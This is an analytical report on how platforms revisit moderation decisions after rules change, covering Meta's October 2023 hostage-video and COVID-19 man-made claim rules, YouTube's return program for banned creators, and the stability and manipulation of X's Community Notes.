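The method also assumes that the right answer stays fixed while the reviewer changes. That assumption is more reasonable for reading X-rays than for judging insults, because the meaning of a word can change. A moderator who allowed "gammon" last year and removes it today may be tired, or may have learned what the word now means. The right answer can also be unclear at any given time. When two models disagreed about a Bluesky post, two of Majumdar's colleagues agreed only slightly more often than chance about which model was right.

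Checking reviewers against each other doesn't solve this. Lu and colleagues had second reviewers recheck a tenth of the labels and required 95 percent agreement, but reviewers who have all shifted in the same direction will still agree. To detect such a shift, a platform could add posts whose verdicts were settled last year to today's queue. If one reviewer departs from the old verdicts, fatigue is a likely cause, but if most do, the language or their understanding of the rule has probably changed.

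### Posts that the old classifier removed

A better classifier doesn't by itself reopen past decisions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a separate stage of moderation from review and appeals, and a platform can improve detection without changing how it handles review or appeals.

The search that CaseLaw's moderators use to find affected library cases could also find affected removals, if the platform has kept the posts. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts a minute with Bluesky's full policy. At that speed, one installation could rescore a million old removals in about two weeks, so computing time needn't be an obstacle.

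## Removed posts after a rule changes: hostage videos and COVID-19 claims

On November 16, 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began letting all users post a kind of hostage video it had been removing since October 7. The change applied only to new posts, so videos Meta had already removed stayed down. One user whose post had been removed appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. The Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* gives an unusually detailed account of how the rule changed.

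### The rule from October to December 2023

On October 7, Hamas led attacks on Israel from Gaza in which about 1,200 people died and the attackers took roughly 240 hostages. Meta immediately classified the attacks as terrorism. Its policy on dangerous organizations bans third-party footage showing the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even if the poster condemns the attack. Another Meta policy allows people to share kidnapping footage to inform others or plead for help, but the terrorism rule overrides it.

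When violent posts surged, Meta lowered the confidence scores at which its classifiers automatically removed posts from Israel and Gaza. Suppose a platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. If the scores are accurate and the extra posts are spread evenly between the two thresholds, about one in five of the extra removals will be a mistake. Meta accepted more mistaken removals in order to miss fewer violations while its capacity for human review was limited.

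Meta also put known videos of the attacks into its Media Matching Service banks, which remove copies automatically. This would inevitably remove some posts that shared the footage for good reasons, so Meta withheld the strikes that usually come with a removal and can lead to suspension. On October 13 it announced that it would also remove any post it learned of that clearly identified a hostage, even if the post condemned the kidnapping.

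Around that time, a Facebook user posted a video of a woman begging for her life as her kidnappers drive her away on a motorbike. The caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of October 7. A copy was already in a matching bank, and Meta's systems removed the post.

But people's reasons for sharing such footage were changing. Families, including this woman's, were using the videos to campaign for the hostages' release. From about October 16, the Israeli government showed compilations of footage to journalists. Officials and news organizations also shared footage to counter claims that the attacks hadn't happened.

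Around October 20, Meta began to allow footage of the October 7 kidnappings, behind a warning screen, if people shared it to condemn the attack, raise awareness, report news or call for a hostage's release. At first the exception applied only to accounts in cross-check, a program that guarantees extra human review for selected users, because Meta wasn't sure it had enough reviewers to judge everyone's posts. On November 16, Meta extended the exception to all accounts, but only for posts made after that date. It announced the exception on December 5.

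### How a matching bank repeats one judgment

A matching bank typically stores a digital fingerprint of each video that staff have judged. The system compares new uploads with the stored fingerprints and applies the staff's decision to any match, so a single decision can remove thousands of copies.

Meta used a similar method for warning labels during the pandemic. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) reports that Meta labeled about 50 million COVID-19 posts in April 2020 based on around 7,500 fact-checking articles, or nearly 7,000 posts per article.

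Suppose people post 10,000 copies of a video. If a different moderator judges each copy and moderators are wrong 5 percent of the time, there will be about 500 mistakes. If one moderator judges the video and a bank applies that verdict to every copy, there is a 95 percent chance of no mistakes and a 5 percent chance of 10,000. The average is still 500, but with the bank the mistakes come all at once. They are also easier to stop, since changing one entry changes the verdict on every later copy.

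That comparison holds only if every copy should get the same decision. A bank that compares only footage can't distinguish a family's appeal from a post celebrating the kidnapping. Under Meta's original rule this didn't matter, because the footage was banned whatever the caption said. Once the exception made the decision depend on the post's purpose, a match was no longer enough, and somebody had to read the caption. This probably explains much of the four-week gap between the first and second stages of the exception. Classifiers that read a written policy along with the post could now do some of that review.

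### What the November change left down

Suppose two relatives of a hostage post the same video with the same caption, one on November 15 and the other on November 17. The first post stays down and the second stays up behind a warning screen, although only the date differs.

The post in the Board's case fell into this gap. Meta restored it after the Board picked the case, and explains in *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023) that it took into account "updated policy guidance since the original decision". Meta was therefore willing to apply the new rule to an old post once the Board drew attention to it. But the Board takes only a small number of cases, so it can't draw attention to every removed copy of the same video.

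People could have reposted the video after November 16, but for the first 19 days Meta hadn't told them this was allowed.

### The Board's reasoning

The Board ruled on December 19, twelve days after announcing the case, that the original removal was justified. The rule was clear, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting hostage videos in the first week, and there were grave fears that videos of executions would follow. The Geneva Conventions also protect hostages from humiliating exposure to "public curiosity". By withholding strikes, Meta had made a strict rule less harsh on people who meant well.

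Within weeks the strict rule was hindering the hostages' families, and the Board found that Meta should have changed it for everyone before November 16. The Board accepted the idea of a gradual rollout but criticized Meta for using cross-check to do it. Meta had described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, but here used it to give selected accounts a more permissive rule than everyone else.

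So the removal was reasonable on the evidence available in mid-October, but by December it was wrong to leave the post down.

The Board also objected to how Meta restored the video. Meta limited it to adults, put it behind a warning screen, and barred it from recommendations. The Board approved of the warning screen, which lets viewers decide whether to watch. It considered the ban on recommendations disproportionate, because the post raised awareness of a matter of great public interest and children already couldn't see it. Meta acknowledged the disagreement and took no further action.

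Meta had reversed the moderation decision, but its ranking systems were still set to keep the post away from new viewers. A post restored weeks later has usually missed most of its audience, so recommendations may be its best chance of reaching more people.

### Al-Shifa: a removal and an appeal with no human review

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, decided on the same day, concerns an Instagram video from the second week of November. It shows dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta's automated systems removed it without human review under a graphic violence rule that bans visible internal organs. The user appealed, and the systems rejected the appeal, also without human review, because the classifier's confidence score was high.

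After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again and couldn't establish that the video showed internal organs. It also concluded that even if the video did show them, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. Removing this post was a mistake from the start, unlike the hostage video decision, which was sound when made but went out of date.

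An appeal can correct a mistake only if it adds something the first decision lacked, such as a person's judgment or the context in the caption. Relying on the same kind of score again adds nothing and can hide evidence of a mistake. In an earlier case, the Board had asked Meta to reassess items in its matching banks if users often appealed against their removal and often won. Suppose a bank removes 10,000 copies of a video, 300 people appeal, and human reviewers restore 200 of the posts. The high success rate strongly suggests that the video doesn't belong in the bank. If a classifier that makes the same mistake as the bank rejects all 300 appeals, the success rate is zero and the removals appear correct.

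Meta then added the hospital video to a matching bank that did the opposite, keeping identical videos up behind a warning screen. A bank can therefore apply a correction as efficiently as a mistake, at least to later copies. The Board's decision doesn't mention any search for copies Meta had already removed.

The Board thought the lowered thresholds might have made the hospital video's removal more likely. Meta called them temporary, but by December 11, more than two months after the attacks, it had not returned them to their earlier levels. In its December 19 update on the hostage case, Meta gave no date for doing this and said it would publish no further updates because the Board had made no formal recommendations. An expiry date would have helped, because someone at Meta would have had to argue for keeping the lower thresholds. Even after a platform raises its thresholds again, posts it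 removed under the lower ones stay down unless it reviews and restores them.

### The claim that the virus was man-made

On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook added several "debunked" claims to the list of those it removed, including the claim that COVID-19 was man-made. It could also remove groups, pages and accounts that kept sharing such claims. On May 26, the company announced that it would stop removing the man-made claim "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) notes that the change came as President Biden announced he had ordered aides to look into the virus's origin.

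The May announcement is about future removals. It doesn't mention posts that had already been removed, or groups and accounts removed partly because of those posts.

From April 2020, Facebook sent messages to people who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it later removed. By December 2020, these messages showed a thumbnail of the post and explained why it was false. They covered only misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm, so people who saw posts about a man-made virus may never have received one. But a platform could use the same kind of record of who interacted with a post to tell those people that it no longer considered the claim debunked.

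The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* reports that between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts from Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million on appeal, or about 5 percent. The 5 percent figure isn't an error rate, because many people never appeal and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity.

By then Meta was removing posts that made any of about 80 claims. It had asked health authorities about claims when it drew up the list, but it hadn't asked again to find out whether their answers had changed. The public list had no change log, so users couldn't see when Meta had added or removed a claim.

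Meta asked its Oversight Board to review the policy as a whole, including whether labels or lower ranking would now be enough (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*). Meta told the Board that vaccines and milder variants had made the disease less deadly and that people had better information than in early 2020. In April 2023 the Board advised Meta to keep removing dangerous claims while the global health emergency lasted, but to start reassessing each of the 80 claims and to record every change. That June, Meta dropped the rules in countries that no longer considered the pandemic an emergency, including the United States, according to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*.

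### YouTube's way back for banned creators

YouTube's rule against false claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election at first applied only to videos uploaded on or after December 9, 2020, according to the company's log of policy changes. YouTube ended the rule on June 2, 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* says YouTube did so because removals might restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm".

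YouTube later retired its separate COVID-19 rules as well. Its *Medical misinformation policy* attributes this to "the reduced burden of disease". The general medical rules still ban claims that an approved vaccine will cause infertility or alter a person's genes, so a COVID-19 video removed under a retired rule may still violate the current rules.

Neither change brought back the creators whose channels YouTube had closed. On September 23, 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, promised to let such creators return in a letter answering subpoenas from the House Judiciary Committee. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* quotes the letter's offer of "an opportunity for all creators to rejoin the platform" if YouTube had closed their channels for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules that were no longer in effect.

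The program that opened on October 9 is broader than that promise in some ways and narrower in others. Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025) describes it as focused on people banned under retired rules, but YouTube also accepts requests from some creators who broke rules that still exist. The program excludes people banned for copyright infringement or for violating YouTube's "Creator Responsibility" policies, and people who deleted their channel or Google account can't see the option to apply. Everyone else must wait a year after the ban before applying. YouTube then decides case by case, considering how severe or persistent the violations were and whether the creator's behavior, on or off the platform, has harmed or might still harm its community.

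A successful applicant gets a new channel without the old videos or subscribers. The creator can re-upload old videos that meet the current rules, but has to qualify for YouTube's partner program again to earn money from the channel.

An ordinary appeal offers much more, because a creator who wins gets the old channel back. YouTube judges appeals by the rules in force at the time of the appeal, so retiring a rule can help a banned creator win. But creators can appeal only in the first year after a ban, so the people banned earliest, who have been off the platform longest, get the weaker remedy. Suppose YouTube closed one channel in January 2021 and another in September 2022, both for claims about the 2020 election. If the one-year limit applied throughout, the second creator could have appealed under the new rule in the summer of 2023 and recovered the old channel. The first creator's time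 to appeal ran out in January 2022, before the rule changed, so that creator can only apply for an empty channel.

There is little evidence of results. In its help pages, YouTube still calls the program a gradual pilot that isn't yet open to every eligible creator. It gives no figures for requests or approvals, so the promise to "all creators" can't be checked against the number who have returned.

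YouTube has since begun testing a gentler approach for channels facing termination over certain kinds of spam. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that channel owners get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or can delete everything and keep their subscribers, channel name and monetization status. Offering a remedy before termination lets owners keep their audience, which the return program can't do.

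### New evidence, new purposes and political pressure

A company may reverse a rule because the facts look different, because people are using the same material for a new purpose, or because somebody powerful wants the rule gone. Not all of the reasons Meta and YouTube gave fit these categories.

| Rule | In force | Reason the company gave for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: no claims that the virus was man-made | February 8 to May 26, 2021 | Investigations into the origin were continuing |
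| Meta: no footage of the October 7 kidnappings | October 7 to November 16, 2023, for most users | People were sharing it to help the hostages |
| YouTube: no false claims of fraud in the 2020 election | December 2020 to June 2023 | The rule might restrict speech without reducing harm |
| YouTube: separate COVID-19 rules | 2020 to late 2024 or early 2025 | The disease had become less of a burden |

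The hostage case is the clearest. The Board describes in detail the families' campaigns and the new uses of the footage, which explain the exception without assuming political pressure. The Board's involvement explains why one particular post was restored, but the exception was already in place.

Facebook stopped removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, citing investigations that were still under way. The investigations had not established that the claim was true, but Facebook had been removing it on the grounds that experts had debunked it, and the company could no longer say that the question was settled.

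Pressure is a better-supported explanation for the original ban. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) presents the Republican majority's case that the White House coerced Facebook, Google and Amazon into removing content. There is some direct evidence of pressure over the banned COVID-19 claim. In July 2021, a Facebook employee told a senior executive that the company had removed the claim because of pressure from the administration and others. The health bodies' advice could also have played a part.

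YouTube ended its election rule without any new evidence of fraud, and it still called the claims false when it began allowing them. It changed the rule because it had reconsidered whether removing the claims did more good than harm. That is a legitimate reason, but YouTube offered little support for it. When a reporter asked how the company had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson referred the reporter back to the company's statement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

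Political pressure looks most likely in the offer to banned creators. YouTube made the offer more than two years after the election rule ended, in reply to congressional subpoenas. Within days, it agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over the suspension of his account. Tubefilter's *YouTube is fine with creators spreading misinformation, actually* (2025) calls the offer a capitulation to the Trump administration. This evidence is circumstantial, but nothing that had happened to the old videos easily explains the timing.

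The same letter accused Biden administration officials of pressing YouTube to remove pandemic videos that broke none of its rules. Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that none of the 20 Alphabet employees it had interviewed had described coercion or undue pressure. Raskin also pointed out that YouTube had been removing COVID-19 videos since February 2020 and had removed about 200,000 by that October, when Trump was president. These points are strong evidence against the idea that the Biden White House created YouTube's policy. Officials could still have pressed for particular removals in conversations these employees didn't take part in or remember.

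A good argument for the return program, whatever its motive, is that a lifetime ban is a severe penalty and hard to justify once the platform allows the speech that led to it. Critics can answer that the creators repeatedly broke rules in force at the time, and that the claims about the election are as false now as they were then. Both arguments can be right, which is a reason to prefer a fresh start on probation to either a permanent ban or full reinstatement. The motive still matters, because if a company reopens bans when politicians demand it, people whose bans don't interest any politician may wait much longer.

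The reason for a reversal also determines how to correct the training data. If an old post's only label is "misinformation" and the election rule ends, keeping the label trains the next classifier to remove videos that are now allowed, but deleting it discards the finding that the claim is false. Separate labels for "false" and "against the rules" avoid this problem, because only the second has to change. For the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, the first label should also change, from "false" to "unsettled". For the hostage videos, engineers would have to relabel posts one at a time, according to their captions.

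### The costs of leaving posts down and of reopening them

Reviewing all 27 million of Meta's COVID-19 removals by hand, at one minute each, would take 450,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 200 people. A model given the policy could do a first pass much faster, so wrong decisions are likely to be a bigger problem than the workload.

Suppose Meta had removed 10,000 copies of a hostage video before November 16, of which 8,000 raised awareness and 2,000 celebrated the attack.

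| Choice | Awareness posts left down | Celebratory posts restored |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything down | 8,000 | 0 |
| Restore everything | 0 | 2,000 |
| Restore according to a check of each caption that is right 95 percent of the time | 400 | 100 |

Checking the captions produces far fewer mistakes in total, but a platform might reasonably decide that one celebratory post does more harm than several missing awareness posts. It could then have people confirm each restoration. With these numbers, they would have to review 7,700 posts, which is feasible for one video but not for every video in a bank.

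Restoring a post late undoes only part of the harm of removing it, and can do harm itself. A family that posted a video to win a hostage's release may not want it to reappear after the hostage has come home or died. The Board insisted that the exception should serve the hostages' interests and that Meta should keep reviewing it. For old posts like these, a platform could tell the owners about the new rule and offer to restore their posts, so that it doesn't restore any against their wishes. This would also mean less work, because only owners who still care will reply.

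Penalties still affect an account after interest in the removed post has faded. Suppose a platform closes accounts after three strikes, and two of an account's three strikes came from a rule that it later withdrew. Even if none of the posts is worth restoring, the account remains closed with only one violation of the current rules. A platform with limited staff should probably recalculate penalties first. It can do so without judging the posts again if it recorded which rule each strike came from.

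Leaving old removals alone is predictable, and it doesn't reward people who ignored a rule in the hope that it would change. Reopening them can also put false health advice back in circulation when a rule ended for reasons other than the truth of the claim. These reasons to leave removals in place are strongest for repeat offenders and dangerous claims, but weak for someone like the user in the hostage case, who was trying to help and whose post Meta would have accepted a few weeks later.

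How hard a decision is to reverse also depends on what the platform first did. If Facebook had labeled posts claiming that the virus was man-made as unproven, it could have edited the label in May 2021 and left the posts and their replies in place. Crowd-written fact-checks on X can also change after they appear. This is a good reason to prefer labels to removal for claims that experts are still investigating, unless the danger is immediate.

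### The records a platform needs

When a rule changes, a platform has to find the posts it removed under that rule before it can reopen those decisions. If it didn't record which rule each post broke, it has to search all its removals.

| Record | Use after a change |
|---|---|
| The post, with its caption and date | Judge it again under the new rule |
| The exact clause or claim, and the version of the rule | Find removals under a clause that has changed |
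| The matching-bank entry | Find every copy removed by one verdict |
| The classifier's score and the threshold at the time | Find posts that only a temporary threshold caught |
| Whether a person reviewed the removal or the appeal | Start with posts that nobody has looked at |
| Strikes and bans that followed | Recalculate penalties |
| People who reacted to the post | Send them a correction |

In the earlier example of a threshold lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, the fourth record would identify exactly the posts that scored between those values. In the hostage case, Meta could have used the third record to list the copies it had removed between October 7 and November 16.

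Curation systems should also record when rules change. Deseret News (2025), citing Alphabet's letter, reports that YouTube had retired its separate COVID-19 rules by December 2024, but YouTube's log lists the change under March 2025. In 2025, a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform* said the change happened "earlier this year". A system can't determine from these dates whether the old rules still applied to a video YouTube removed in January 2025.

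Platforms also eventually delete the posts they take down. Meta keeps them for one year. That was longer than the 107 days before it again allowed the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, and longer than the 40-day gap for the hostage videos. YouTube's election rule lasted 30 months, so under a one-year limit, posts removed in the first 18 months would have been gone by the time the rule ended. The Board urged Meta to preserve possible evidence of war crimes for longer, since courts may need it years later.

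Keeping every removed post indefinitely would create risks, because some contain private information or images of abuse. The record of the decision is much smaller and usually less sensitive than the post. A platform could delete the video after a year but keep a record of the rule applied, the date, the score and the penalty. It could then cancel an outdated strike without seeing the video again, and invite the owner to upload it again if they still have a copy.

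## Community Notes on X: fact-checks whose status keeps changing

Community Notes, X's fact-checking program, constantly revises its decisions, whereas Meta and YouTube changed their rules only a few times and most of the posts they had removed stayed down. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes to show. The algorithm recalculates as ratings arrive, so a note that appears under a post in the morning can be gone by evening.

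### From draft to display

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a note gets published. Contributors start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. A new note starts as "needs more ratings". Once it has at least five ratings, the algorithm can change its status to "helpful" or "not helpful". The public sees only notes with the status "helpful".

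According to X, a note needs favorable ratings from "contributors from different points of view", not just a majority of favorable ratings. X infers contributors' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes rather than asking about their politics.

A note's status can change for two weeks, and then X locks it. X introduced the lock in January 2023 and also applied it to notes that were already more than two weeks old. The lock limits how long people can dispute a note. But if a laboratory report disproves a note in the third week, the note stays up, and contributors can only add a new one.

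In 2023, X also began to alert people who had liked, reposted or replied to a post if a note later appeared on it. People who had only read the post got no alert.

### How the score rewards agreement across sides

The algorithm tries to predict every rating from a few numbers about the rater and the note. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula:

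r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note n by user u, on a scale where 1 is "helpful", 0.5 is "somewhat helpful" and 0 is "not helpful".
- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this rater.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's viewpoint. Each is a single number that can be positive or negative, and their product is positive when the two have the same sign.
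- iₙ is the helpfulness of the note beyond what the other terms explain. This is the note's score.

The algorithm chooses the numbers that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so ratings are attributed to viewpoint wherever possible. *Community Notes by X* explains that the score then measures how far the ratings differ from what the ideological part of the model predicts.

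If only one side likes a note, fₙ can account for the ratings and iₙ stays low. If both sides like it, changing fₙ doesn't help, because any value that raises the predicted rating for one side lowers it for the other. The model can then fit the ratings only by raising iₙ.

For example, suppose raters belong to two groups that usually disagree, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Assume also that μ + iᵤ is 0.35 for every rater. If we ignore the penalties, the note's score is the average of the two groups' approval rates, minus 0.35. X shows the note if the score is at least 0.40, the usual cutoff for the main model.

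| | Group A | Group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the note appears | 36 of 40 say "helpful" (90%) | 8 of 10 say "helpful" (80%) | 0.50 |
| The next day | 76 of 80 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.325 |

The note disappears because ten more people in group B rated it unhelpful, though five would have been enough. Forty new favorable ratings from group A couldn't prevent this, because each group's approval rate counts equally no matter how many raters the group has. Overall, 84 of the 100 ratings are still favorable.

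### Three in ten visible notes disappear

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs studied 437,396 notes from the program's public launch in late 2022 to July 2024. Only 43,782 of them (10 percent) ever became visible, and 13,202 of those (30.2 percent) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Some posts had more than one visible note, and 33.7 percent of posts with a visible note lost at least one.

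Notes on political and health posts disappeared more often than other notes, while notes on posts about science or the economy disappeared less often. Notes were also less stable on posts by verified accounts, accounts with many followers, and left-leaning authors.

The researchers compared the ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings rose by 39 percent overall, by 90 percent for notes that later disappeared, and by 17 percent for notes that stayed up. Most of the new ratings were favorable in both groups. But a small set of raters, whose past ratings tended to conflict with those of the note's writer, turned against the notes after they appeared, and much more sharply against those that later disappeared. These raters gave only 7.9 percent of the ratings in that period.

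Chuai and colleagues then reran the algorithm without the ratings these opponents gave after the notes were displayed. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers conclude that the disappearances reflect polarized or strategic rating more than the quality of the notes.

### New information, bias or luck

Some withdrawals are surely correct. If a note says on Monday that no engineer has inspected a dam, and the inspectors publish their report on Tuesday, raters who then vote the note down are keeping the record up to date.

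The study does have evidence of bias. After display, opponents became more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources, which poor research in the notes can't easily explain. The rerun is weaker evidence because the algorithm is supposed to hide notes that one side rejects. Leaving out that side's ratings will raise the score whether the ratings were prejudiced or well founded. A higher score also doesn't mean the note would have stayed above the cutoff.

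Chance can also cause a note to be withdrawn. In the example above, suppose 90 percent of group A but only half of group B would find a note helpful. Its true score is 0.35, too low for display. But there is a 38 percent chance that at least six of ten ratings from group B will be favorable, which would lift the score to 0.40 or more. The note would appear, then be withdrawn as later ratings lowered its score, without any new facts or bias.

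X has tried to reduce the role of luck. Since March 2025, every note that reaches the cutoff has waited 30 minutes while contributors preview and rate it. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status, X can extend the wait by up to 180 minutes, compared with 30 before. The model may delay as many as 60 percent of the notes that would have kept their status. The data on withdrawals end before this change, so the share of notes withdrawn may now be lower.

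Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. Ratings show that people rejected a note but not whether it was wrong. Independent fact-checkers could check the accuracy of a sample of withdrawn notes twice, first using the evidence available when each note appeared and then the evidence available when it disappeared. If a note was accurate on both dates, new information doesn't explain its withdrawal.

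### Manipulating the revisions

Because a note's status depends on users' ratings, people can organize to get a note hidden. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the post, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its Telegram channel of more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about 24 hours the note lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, since three in ten visible notes disappear anyway.

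Late raters also put little of their own record at risk. X gives more weight to contributors with a good record, but Community Notes' *Contributor Scores* explains that a rating normally counts toward that record only if it comes before the note's first verdict. Later ratings still affect the note, so late raters can push a visible note back to "needs more ratings" without hurting their record. The rule probably exists to stop people from building a good record by copying a known verdict.

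In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated group could suppress helpful notes with one political leaning while other notes appeared as usual. Such an attack is detectable as a drop in the number of published notes with that leaning. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that attackers could also push up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the cutoff with fewer than ten ratings each, using accounts whose rating histories made them look like people with different viewpoints. X responded by adding a filter based on a population sample.

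Defenses against manipulation can also block honest corrections. If the algorithm discounted a rush of negative ratings after a note was displayed, it would also discount ratings from people who had just learned that the note was false. One compromise would be to mark the note as disputed and ask a random sample of contributors to rate it. People organizing a campaign against the note couldn't choose who was asked, and the sample's ratings would still reflect a real change in the evidence.

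### What delay costs

Most notes never get a verdict, and those that do often get it late. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined 30,791 notes on health posts in *Beyond the Crowd* and found that 87.9 percent never left "needs more ratings". The median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the first verdict took another 7.2 hours. Across all topics, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note. The average was 65.7 hours because some notes took many days.

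Posts spread faster than notes appear. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours before a note appears and an average half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite evidence that shares fall by about half once a note is visible, with smaller falls in replies and views.

Suppose the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, and a visible note halves whatever reposting remains.

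| Note appears after | Reposts already made | Reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 9.25 hours | 64% | 18% |
| 18.1 hours | 87% | 7% |

The second row adds a three-hour wait to the first, showing that waiting longer for a stable verdict allows more reposts before the note appears. By the same arithmetic, a note that appeared after 6.25 hours and disappeared a day later would still have been visible for 93 percent of the remaining reposts. A late note is therefore usually worse for limiting spread than an unstable one. Withdrawing a note matters more for people who find the post weeks later through a search or a link.

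### What authors do after a note

Notes might still do good if they made the people they correct more careful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. For comparison, they used similar posts with a proposed note that never became visible.

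After a first visible note, authors' posting changed by −0.1 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval: −2.7 to +2.6 percent). The number of posts that a GPT model classified as misleading didn't change significantly either.

The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand did post more after the note, by 10.2 percent. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3 percent, but that increase is no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers couldn't observe whether users had read or accepted the notes, and something else may have made these accounts more active at the same time. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that a note leads people to publish fewer misleading posts.

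### Notes that AI writes and people rate

Since June 2025, contributors have been able to build AI bots that submit notes to X, while people still decide which notes appear. AI can shorten the wait for a first note and may also write better notes. Wu and colleagues tested 15 language models on health posts and found that those with more than 14 billion parameters wrote more helpful notes than people did.

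However, AI judges did the scoring in that test. Only 73 percent of the human-written notes that contributors had rated helpful passed the judges' checks for relevance, correctness and helpfulness. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Some of the disagreement may come from the judges' errors. But if the researchers are right, helpful status is an imperfect proxy for truth even when nobody is trying to manipulate the ratings.

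In February 2026, X added collaborative notes, which its language model Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all 19,146 versions up to May 5. Before issuing a new version, the system checks whether the underlying story has changed, whether it should adopt any suggestions, and whether the new text would differ enough to matter. It requires a stronger reason to change a note that already has helpful status, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. Ordinary notes have no revision step, and raters can only vote the existing text up or down.

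The last version of a collaborative note scored higher on average than the first, and the notes with the most revisions improved the most, but few of the notes ever appeared. Grok adopted 38 percent of suggestions that criticized a source but only 1 percent of those that expressed a value judgment.

| Type of note | Reached helpful status | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 14.1% | 12 |
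| Human-written | 9.0% | 23 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

A shortage of ratings is probably a large part of the problem. The system treats each revision as a new note that needs its own ratings. Only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and the figure fell to 22 percent by the fifth. So a revision that corrects a mistake also discards most of the evidence that people found the note useful.

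De and colleagues suggest carrying some of that evidence forward. For example, if people who rated both versions gave the new one 0.2 more on average, the system could apply a similar increase to ratings from people who rated only the old one. The comparison with other notes is also somewhat unfair to collaborative notes, because 76.5 percent of the posts they covered had no other kind of note and may have been harder to check.

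### Attaching notes to earlier copies of a claim

False claims often recur, and contributors then have to write and rate a new note for each post. X already shows some notes on other posts that contain the same image or video. Arora and colleagues tested whether notes could also be reused on posts that repeat a claim in words, and on another platform.

Researchers took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in the last week of May 2026 and searched for them in 12.8 million Bluesky posts from that week and the next. Two of the researchers judged the candidate matches by hand. Of the 340 claims, 140 appeared in a total of 916 posts. A helpful note already existed when 438 of those posts appeared. The other 478 came before the note, so a system would have to go back and add it.

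Going back is often worthwhile. The median wait for those 478 posts would have been 0.52 days, and 64 percent of them could have received the note sooner after posting than the original post on X did. A system that didn't go back would miss more than half of the copies.

The researchers also built an automatic version. It discards Bluesky posts that don't resemble any claim with a note, finds the three most similar notes for each remaining post, and asks a language model whether any of them applies. It recovered 70 percent of the known matches and cost about $151 per million posts. In a separate test on new posts, 72.6 percent of its matches were correct. More than a quarter of the notes would have appeared under posts they didn't fit, which is too many for a system that runs without human review.

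Some of these errors may occur because a note describes the situation on one day without stating when it stops applying. Suppose a post claims that temperatures in a country have reached 55°C today, and a note gives measurements closer to 47°C. The note doesn't apply to a later post about a forecast of 55°C, even though the two posts share most of their words.

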